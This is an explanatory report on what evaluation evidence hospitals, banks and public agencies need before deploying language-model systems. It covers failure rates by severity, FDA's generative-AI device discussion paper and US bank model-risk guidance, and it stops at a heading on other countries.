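# Risk profiles of language models for risk-averse sectors: the evaluation results needed before deployment

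## What a risk profile is and who needs one

A risk profile of a language model describes how a system built on that model fails in a stated use. It consists of risk statements, each giving the rate or number of failures of a particular kind and severity, the uncertainty of that figure, and the conditions under which it holds. Hospitals, banks and public agencies need risk profiles because they are considering language models for work in which a mistake can injure people or cost them money, and they have to decide beforehand whether the mistakes will be few and mild enough. No common format exists yet, though *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) proposed a standard one.

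### Language models and their varying output

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until it gives high probability to the words that come next. To write text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do tools that summarise medical records or answer bank customers.

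The program usually picks each token at random, giving likelier tokens a higher chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature zero, it should always take the likeliest token and so produce the same text from the same input, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically". In the tests of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so in under a tenth of cases. Both are small, older models, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that their outputs varied at all.

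*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers choose from the randomness of the implementation, which remains when sampling is switched off. Servers process requests in batches, and engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, traced most of the variation to batch sizes that change with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the machine adds and rounds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

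Two clinicians who submit the same record to a summarization tool may get different summaries, one of them wrong. A good demonstration shows that the tool can produce a correct summary, but measuring how often it does requires repeated runs over many cases.

### The system as the thing to assess

A hospital or bank would deploy an AI system, which includes more than the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for the boundary between models and systems. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model similarly needs further components to become a system.

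A risk profile covers the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and human review. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly counts human oversight as part of a deployed AI system. Its example of a maintenance assistant shows why people should be included. The search component retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single part appears to have failed.

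The size of the effect is easiest to see in programming, where many test results are public. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for the same models under different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its context, runs its tools and checks its output. On the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

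That position paper is about long tasks with many steps and excludes short tasks from its thesis, so a summary that a model writes in one pass may depend less on the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that the same change of harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. It also points out that earlier comparisons had not measured whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same harness does.

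Evidence from medicine is more limited but more relevant to the question. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts, 25 for each version of the system. When the team rewrote the instructions, omissions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment fell from 24 to 10. When it instead added what looked like a sensible precaution, a step that extracted facts from the transcript before drafting, equally serious hallucinations (statements with no basis in the transcript) rose from 4 to 25. With only 25 notes per version, chance may have affected these results. The team works for Tortus, a company that sells such software, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the second result. In a study of stroke care, *A Multiagent Large Language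 Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, the mean hallucination rate was 33.6% for the model alone and 20.6% for a larger system that combined several model-driven components.

Engineers who certify other machines already assess them for a particular use. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). Much safety research on language models, by contrast, looks at the model apart from any use.

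### An invented hospital group and the basic terms

A hypothetical hospital group is considering a tool to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient now takes and what follow-up is needed. The group issues 100,000 of them a year. The tool would read the patient's record and write a draft, and a clinician would check, correct and sign each one. The group has not tested anything yet. The example is realistic, since *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a similar arrangement in a 290-bed general hospital in Japan.

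| Term | Meaning | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule | A set of past patient records, with rules for marking the drafts |
| Failure mode | A distinct way in which the system goes wrong | The draft leaves out an allergy |
| Severity | How much harm a failure does if nobody corrects it | A misspelt ward name does none; a tenfold dose may kill |
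| Exposure | How many times the system will be used in a period, and by or on whom | 100,000 summaries a year, for patients leaving hospital |
| Tolerance | The highest rate or number of failures of a given severity that the decision maker will accept | A ceiling that the group has yet to set |
| Tail risk | The risk from failures that are rare but severe | One patient in many thousands goes home with another patient's medicines list |

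Risk has two components, the probability of harm and its severity. Both appear in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019), and in the EU AI Act's legal definition of risk (European Commission, *Article 3*).

Evaluators need to define grades of severity before they count errors. The doctors who worked with Asgari and colleagues used two grades. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. By this definition, a wrong dose is a major error even if the clinician who signs the summary would have spotted it, because the chance of spotting it needs to be measured separately.

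Multiplying a system's failure rate by its exposure, meaning how often it is used, gives an estimate of how many people its failures will affect. If one draft summary in 10,000 contains a failure, 100,000 summaries a year will affect about ten patients. Exposure is also needed to work out a rate from a count of errors. Ten reported errors would be alarming in a thousand drafts but reassuring in a million. Pan and colleagues find that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, so published incident counts cannot serve as rates.

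Testing can supply every term in the table except the tolerance. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. BSI, the British standards body, publishes guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models. The hospital group will therefore have to choose its own tolerance and justify it.

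### Why one score cannot settle the decision

Suppose a benefits agency compares two letter-drafting systems on a benchmark of 1,000 letters, each containing 20 facts. The score is the share of the 20,000 facts that are right. Both systems get 200 facts wrong, so both score 99%.

System A makes one minor error in each of 200 letters, such as a misspelt street or a missing middle initial. System B makes all its errors in ten letters, where it takes every fact from another claimant's file. Those ten letters stop payments to people entitled to them and disclose a stranger's income. The agency sends 50,000 letters a year, so at the same rates it should expect about 10,000 letters with a minor error from A, or about 500 that do serious damage from B.

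Another scoring rule does not rescue the comparison. If the agency counts letters free of any error, A drops to 80% while B keeps its 99%, and the more dangerous system wins. Multiplying probability by severity can mislead too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate a safety score from the share of tasks in which a system breaks a rule and the average severity of those breaches:

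safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

They set severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If every faulty letter counts as a violation, A scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95 and B scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. B again scores higher, because this scale treats a wrongly stopped payment as only four times as bad as a misspelt street name. The agency could choose steeper weights, but then the ranking would depend on the weights it chose.

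Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They leave safety out of the overall average because an average can hide tail risk, such as a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A risk profile gives each grade of severity its own rate and tolerance, so the agency would see a 1% rate of grave failures for B whatever its accuracy.

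Published research seldom gives figures in that form. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of medical summarisation and found only one that analysed the risk to patients. Researchers who do grade harm may report only the mean, though a hospital would also want to know about the worst errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, two older OpenAI models left out relevant facts and invented others in summaries of 100 emergency visits, and the errors had a low potential for harm on average.

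### What makes a sector risk-averse

An advertising agency can reasonably ask for far less evidence than a hospital using the same model, because its mistakes are easier to reverse. If its newsletter contains an error, it can send a correction. Correcting a patient's dose after a week may not undo the harm, and a family that has lost its home over a missed benefit payment may not get it back when the benefits office apologises.

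Organisations can also face legal liability for what their systems produce. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, recounted by Pan and colleagues, a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, over obscene output, and attributed the fault to the system they had built, not to the underlying model. Two cases don't establish a general rule, but in both the organisation that had offered the system to the public was held responsible.

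Banks and public agencies also have a duty to justify their decisions. A person who is refused a loan may ask why, and the bank cannot justify the refusal by saying that a model wrote it. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports on a June 2024 workshop of finance and technology experts. It warns that regulation and concern for their reputation may keep financial institutions from deploying systems that they cannot explain or whose output they cannot predict. Eight of 21 respondents said that their organisations already used language models in financing and investment, but only three of 20 said that their organisations used them to communicate with the public. Both numbers have probably risen since. The paper suggests that firms are more hesitant to use the models with customers because the reputational and compliance risks are more direct.

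The acceptable failure rate also depends on the balance between gains and losses. If each use of a tool saves an amount *g* and each serious failure costs *L*, the tool saves money overall only while the failure rate stays below *g*/*L*. An office that saves €2 a letter and loses €20 on a bad one breaks even at one bad letter in ten. A bank that saves the same €2 but loses €20,000 on a bad letter breaks even at one in 10,000. Many losses in medicine have no agreed monetary value, so decision makers there set a tolerance for each severity directly. Keeping the present way of working also carries risk, because people make errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions in the average clinical note written by a human.

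### Who decides what

The regulator decides whether a supplier may sell the system, or anyone may use it, for a given purpose. This decision covers many buyers at once and rests largely on the use that the supplier declares (the "intended purpose" in the AI Act). The question of what evidence regulators should ask for is still partly open. The US Food and Drug Administration invited comments on it in 2026, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance or policy.

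Even after a device is approved for sale, a hospital must still decide whether to use it in a particular clinical procedure. ISO leaves that decision outside its standard because someone has to weigh the remaining risks against the benefits of that procedure.

The procurer decides which product to buy and on what terms. To compare the candidates, the procurer needs results for each on the same tasks, under the same scoring rule and with severe failures counted separately. The terms matter because a supplier can change the system after the sale. A contract can require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model and to hand over its records of failures.

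The deployment team decides which tasks to use the system for and what checks to require. The team knows which wards keep long, disorganized records and how many minutes a clinician can spend on a draft at the end of a shift. It can allow the system for routine operations, withhold it from intensive care, or require a pharmacist to check every list of medicines.

The AI Act divides these roles slightly differently. The supplier is the "provider", and the hospital group, including both its purchasing office and its clinical team, is the "deployer". If the group developed the tool itself and put it into service under its own name, it would also be a provider.

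The group's deployment plan already includes one check, the clinician's signature. The protection it gives depends on the share of errors that clinicians correct before they sign, which nobody in the group knows yet.

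## What medical regulators ask to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including some software, may be sold in the United States. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound), which includes language models. In it, FDA asks the public 26 questions and describes tests it might one day ask manufacturers to run. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and FDA says it does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. A hospital can still use the paper now as a list of results to request from a supplier.

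### Grading a function by independence and consequence

FDA is considering a grid with two axes, and would expect more evidence for a function the further it falls along either one. The first axis is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a risk score for heart disease. Functions at the next level direct someone to act, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act alone. The second axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

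Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, reproduces several of the agency's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, although the software only gives advice. Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke, with no clinician involved, ranks near the top on both axes. Software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without a clinician would be just as independent but would rank below the stroke example because a mistake would usually do less harm.

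Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower a function's position, because FDA would judge how directive the output is in substance. FDA would also assess realistic conversations from start to finish, because a conversation can start with general information and end with an instruction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the user matters, because patients may be less able than professionals to tell whether an output is reliable. FDA raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in place of specialists.

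The hypothetical hospital group's discharge tool would rank fairly low on the first axis, since it only writes a draft for a clinician to sign. It could still rank high on the second, because a draft might give the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The grid might not apply at all, because the FDA notes that documentation software may not count as a medical device. In that case, no device regulator would examine the tool before the group bought it, and the group would have to obtain all the evidence itself.

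### Ten things to test

The FDA calls its approach to testing "competency-based". Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the approach is modeled on how doctors are evaluated. Examiners test a doctor on a range of abilities rather than on every case that might come up, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. Manufacturers can't test every sentence a user might type, so the corresponding steps for devices would be benchmarking, which involves no patient care, and clinical confirmation, which comes closer to real practice.

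According to Innolitics, FDA would want the manufacturer to test the finished product as users will receive it in both steps. A supplier that presents only the underlying model's medical exam score has therefore not yet given evidence about its product.

The paper lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The first two columns below follow Innolitics' account. The third gives figures that these tests could add to a risk profile, though FDA has not prescribed any of them.

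| Element | What the tests examine | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether the device directs urgent cases to care, and how soon | Share of emergencies missed; share of harmless cases escalated; time to escalation |
| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, emotional manipulation, long conversations that wander off the task | Share of attempts that succeed; share of proper requests refused |
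| Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information; handing over to a clinician | Error rate among answers given with confidence |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs | Error rate at each grade of severity |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early | Share of cases with a necessary question or likely diagnosis missing |
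| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | Share of wrong doses, and the size of the largest errors |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, users' readiness to trust a machine | Share of users who misunderstand the output or accept a planted error |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered inputs | Share of cases in which the result changes |
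| Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy | A separate error rate for each group |
| Agentic conduct (carrying out tasks in several steps) | Safe planning, noticing faulty tools, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps | Unsafe or unapproved actions per 1,000 tasks |

Some of these elements need two rates because a device can make two opposite kinds of error. Software that sends everybody to the emergency department never misses a heart attack, but FDA would count the needless visits as harm. Suppose two devices each assess 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an emergency. One misses five emergencies and sends 90 other patients to hospital needlessly, while the other misses 50 and sends 45 needlessly. Both are right for 90.5% of patients, but the second misses ten times as many emergencies.

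For the discharge tool, the most relevant elements would be calculation, communication, reproducibility and fidelity to the patient's record. Agentic conduct would matter only if the tool could also take actions, such as booking the follow-up appointment or sending the prescription.

### Who marks the results

Manufacturers would have to set their methods and pass marks before testing, so they could not choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. They would base the marking rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The people who apply the rules, whom FDA calls adjudicators, would be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the model inside it.

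The independence requirement would also apply if the adjudicator were an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. Innolitics infers from this that FDA would accept such judges if they were also qualified in the clinical subject and humans had checked a sample of their grades. In the consultancy's example, experts mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and a judge trained on their marks grades the rest. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to FDA that engineers and radiologists audit the judge and accept it only if they agreed with more than 95% of its grades.

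That threshold would be too loose for rare, serious errors. If one report in 100 contains a serious error, a judge that passes every report agrees with the experts 99% of the time and finds none of the errors. Anyone who relies on an LLM judge should therefore ask what share of serious errors it detects, as well as how often it agrees with experts.

The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets or run parts of the assessment. A shared test would let a hospital compare products directly, which is hard when each supplier writes its own. But publicly available tests have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in the model's training data, most products may already score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble the device's intended patients.

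### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A device can do well on a benchmark and still fail in a clinic. FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The manufacturer runs the device on data from real past patients, and may add artificial cases where real ones are scarce. Nobody's care depends on the outputs.
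2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs on live cases, but its outputs are recorded and kept out of care. Testers see how it copes with current patients and with the hospital's own data feeds.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients. They can show how a whole conversation unfolds, including what the device does when a patient is vague or changes the story.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases. In a blinded version they do not know whether they are judging the device or a colleague.
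5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients from the time the device enters their care, and in some studies assign them at random to care with or without it. This is the most direct way to learn whether the device changes what happens to patients.

The FDA says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case. A function's position on the grid would determine which forms of evidence the manufacturer has to provide, so a low-risk function might need only the first or second.

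Many outputs have no single correct answer, since two good discharge summaries can differ in almost every sentence. The FDA suggests comparing such outputs with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. If the device and the median clinician each make a serious error in 2% of summaries, the device matches the median clinician. Measured against the panel, however, it fails 2% of the time, which may be more than the hospital will tolerate.

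### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

Open-ended software can fail in ways no tester anticipated. The FDA is therefore asking whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely once it was in use. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmark at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a change in performance over time. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision.

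Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly for exchanging studies before launch for monitoring afterwards. A study before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before the product reaches anyone, and its cost can bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the product and the versions they use. Innolitics proposed this exchange at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the engineering work involved, but the point about unforeseen failures still holds.

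The main drawback is that patients are exposed to the device while the evidence is still coming in. Monitoring can also miss the rarest failures. Suppose a device handles a million cases a year and fails gravely in one of every 50,000, or 20 a year. If clinicians review a random 5,000 of that year's outputs, they have only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one of these failures. Repeating the original benchmark would not help if it never included that kind of failure. User reports could help, but only if users notice the errors and somebody collects the reports.

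Manufacturers, doctors and patients disagree about who should monitor AI devices in use. FDA received more than 100 comments when it consulted the public earlier on such monitoring. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies asked FDA to rely on its existing rules. In its new discussion paper, FDA again asks how to divide the responsibility between manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals.

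The exchange is easier to defend for the poison ivy function than for the stroke function. Wrong recommendations about a rash do little damage before monitoring reveals the pattern, but a clot-dissolving drug given wrongly can kill the first patient. If FDA adopts the exchange, hospitals will buy some devices with less certain failure rates than under a stricter rule, and will need to set aside clinicians' time to check outputs.

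### A confidential file on the underlying model

Most manufacturers of these devices will buy access to a model from another company and may know little about how it was made. FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to supply the missing information. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt for particular tasks. Its developer would send FDA information in confidence, and a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application with the developer's permission.

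The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients and its safeguards. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

Developers have little reason to take part, and FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks some might take part to attract medical customers. Even a complete file would be of limited use to a hospital, because FDA would keep it confidential. The hospital would still have to ask its supplier for the same information and require it in the contract.

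### What FDA has not decided

FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence a manufacturer needs to collect. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not describe the level of scrutiny for each part of the grid. It also notes that FDA does not explain how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III), or which generative AI functions are devices.

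FDA has not settled how large studies of these devices should be, either. It concedes that they "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", so they may not include enough patients to detect a difference in the outcomes that medical trials usually measure. It asks the public how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. This may be the largest gap for a hospital, because the number of cases tested limits how certain anyone can be of a failure rate.

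FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The deadline was 19 October 2026. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for refinements. It also wants FDA to exclude software that does not legally count as a device. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

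Provider groups are more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is good for the device as sold, but weaker for failures that depend on a hospital's own records and staff, which the maker cannot observe without the hospital's help.

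Formal rules may take years. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, manufacturers learned what the FDA would accept from its decisions on individual products.

### Whether FDA has authorised a device with a language model

Sources conflict on whether any medical regulator has cleared software that uses a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared software to use language models that talk to patients. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, has written that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

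In a letter dated 23 December 2025, FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281) as a device that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the dose limits and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. If the patient reports a symptom that the rules do not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

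The letter and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refer only to a "Conversation Service" and do not mention a language model. The company says that this service contains one. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the same design, in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. If that description is right, FDA has authorised a device that uses a language model, and MedTech Dive's statement is too broad. On this evidence, FDA has not authorised a language model to choose a patient's dose.

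The evidence behind the clearance was also much narrower than what the discussion paper describes. UpDoc used a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, here an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. The company submitted tests of the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. If the software recorded a spoken blood sugar reading of 50 as 150, it could calculate the dose from the wrong number. Neither document reports how often such errors occur, so a hospital that wanted a risk profile of UpDoc would have to ask the company for that rate.

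### Device rules in the European Union and Great Britain

Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, said in the FDA press release that the new approach could become "a potential model for regulators around the world". European law already classifies medical software partly by how much harm it could cause. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's compliance before the software is sold. Manufacturers must also evaluate the clinical evidence and monitor the device after sale.

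Great Britain's own device regulations also require clinical evidence, and since June 2025 they have set out manufacturers' monitoring duties in more detail. Neither the EU nor the British regulations give a maximum error rate for software that writes clinical text, so hospitals there must set their own.

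## What bank supervisors, the EU AI Act and public buyers ask to see

Banks were testing statistical models long before language models existed, and they call this work model risk management. A bank may use one model to estimate which borrowers will default and another to spot fraudulent payments. It can lose money if either model is wrong, or if staff use a good model for the wrong purpose. Three US federal agencies issue joint guidance on model risk management: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with a text that excludes language models.

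### How banks validate a model

Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and finding where its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, describes it under three headings.

**Conceptual soundness** concerns a model's design, so validators examine its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran. If the developers built a model of loan defaults on data from ten years of rising house prices, for example, validators would ask whether it can predict defaults when prices fall. Where a model's theory is hard to examine, the agencies accept other methods, such as comparing the model with others.

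**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. If 60 do, the bank needs to adjust or rebuild the model. Developers can run a similar check before launch by testing the model on records from a later period than the data used to build it.

The bank carries out **ongoing monitoring** after launch because customers, products and markets change. It decides in advance how far performance may fall before it has to act.

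SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should then tell users about the model's limits and restrict or closely monitor its use.

How much of this work a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines the importance of its purpose with its "exposure". The agencies use "exposure" to mean how much the model's output weighs in business decisions, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. In a risk profile, however, the word means how often the system is used.

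Most of this also applies to a language model, but outcomes analysis is harder. A bank learns without extra work whether a borrower defaults, but no later event shows whether a letter to a customer was accurate. The bank has to pay someone to compare the letter with the customer's file and decide beforehand what counts as an error.

### What the US agencies left out

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which would have excluded many language tools anyway, such as those that draft letters. The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

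The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, said that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December.

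An opinion article in American Banker argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but took a risk in not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor these systems. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks still have to face the risks.

Bank examiners do seem to be asking about AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that supervisors had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. By October they were increasing their scrutiny, according to six unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape,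 2026) reported that these agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### What still binds American banks

SR 26-2 does not bind banks even for the models it covers. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that failing to follow the guidance will not "alone" lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound practice".

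The OCC and FDIC issued the first binding definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" in August 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Under the definition, as summarized in Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk. The rule took effect on 2 November.

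The same rule governs formal criticisms called Matters Requiring Attention. When announcing the rule, OCC (2026) said examiners would prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, notes examiners may also issue these criticisms when a bank violates banking laws or regulations.

This leaves a gap for errors that hurt customers more than they hurt the bank. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets runs a chatbot that quotes the wrong overdraft fee to 10,000 customers, costing each of them $30. The $300,000 total is trivial for the bank. Unless the wrong quotes broke a law, an examiner would have little basis for formal criticism, however poor the testing. A bank that wants to protect its customers from such errors therefore has to set its own tolerance.

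### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 by announcing a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). The OCC adopted this term after an executive order that autumn, and it covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. Staff prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

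Because SR 26-2 already covers older kinds of model, OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program with authority to make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The FDA is considering a similar principle for medical devices.

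Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework with sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, vendor risk and the ability to recover from failures. Before deployment, a bank may record what a system should and should not do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The bank may also reassess the system after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and tail risk.

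The framework creates no requirements, and nearly every provision describes something that a bank "may" do. The OCC says that banks need not define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk that the board is willing to accept) for AI, though Morrison Foerster lists one among the things that a board may establish. An OCC examiner can therefore ask a bank about its error rates but has no official figure to compare them with.

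### When the bank buys the model

Most banks will buy a language model, or a product built on one, from a vendor. Under SR 26-2, a bank should validate a purchased model and monitor its results even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so this advice does not formally apply to language models, but a bank can still follow it.

Separate guidance covers suppliers in general. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 version, which stays in force until the replacement is final. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives the extended comment deadline as 16 December.

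The proposal would give banks more freedom. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that a bank could accept a supplier with a short history, or one unable to share some of the information requested, if other factors made up for it. The proposal would also remove the detailed lists of points to consider in contracts and monitoring. Examiners would take account of the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk.

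Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, so the freedom to accept less information is a mixed benefit. A bank could buy a chatbot without negotiating with the vendor to see its error rates, but it would still be responsible for the errors.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

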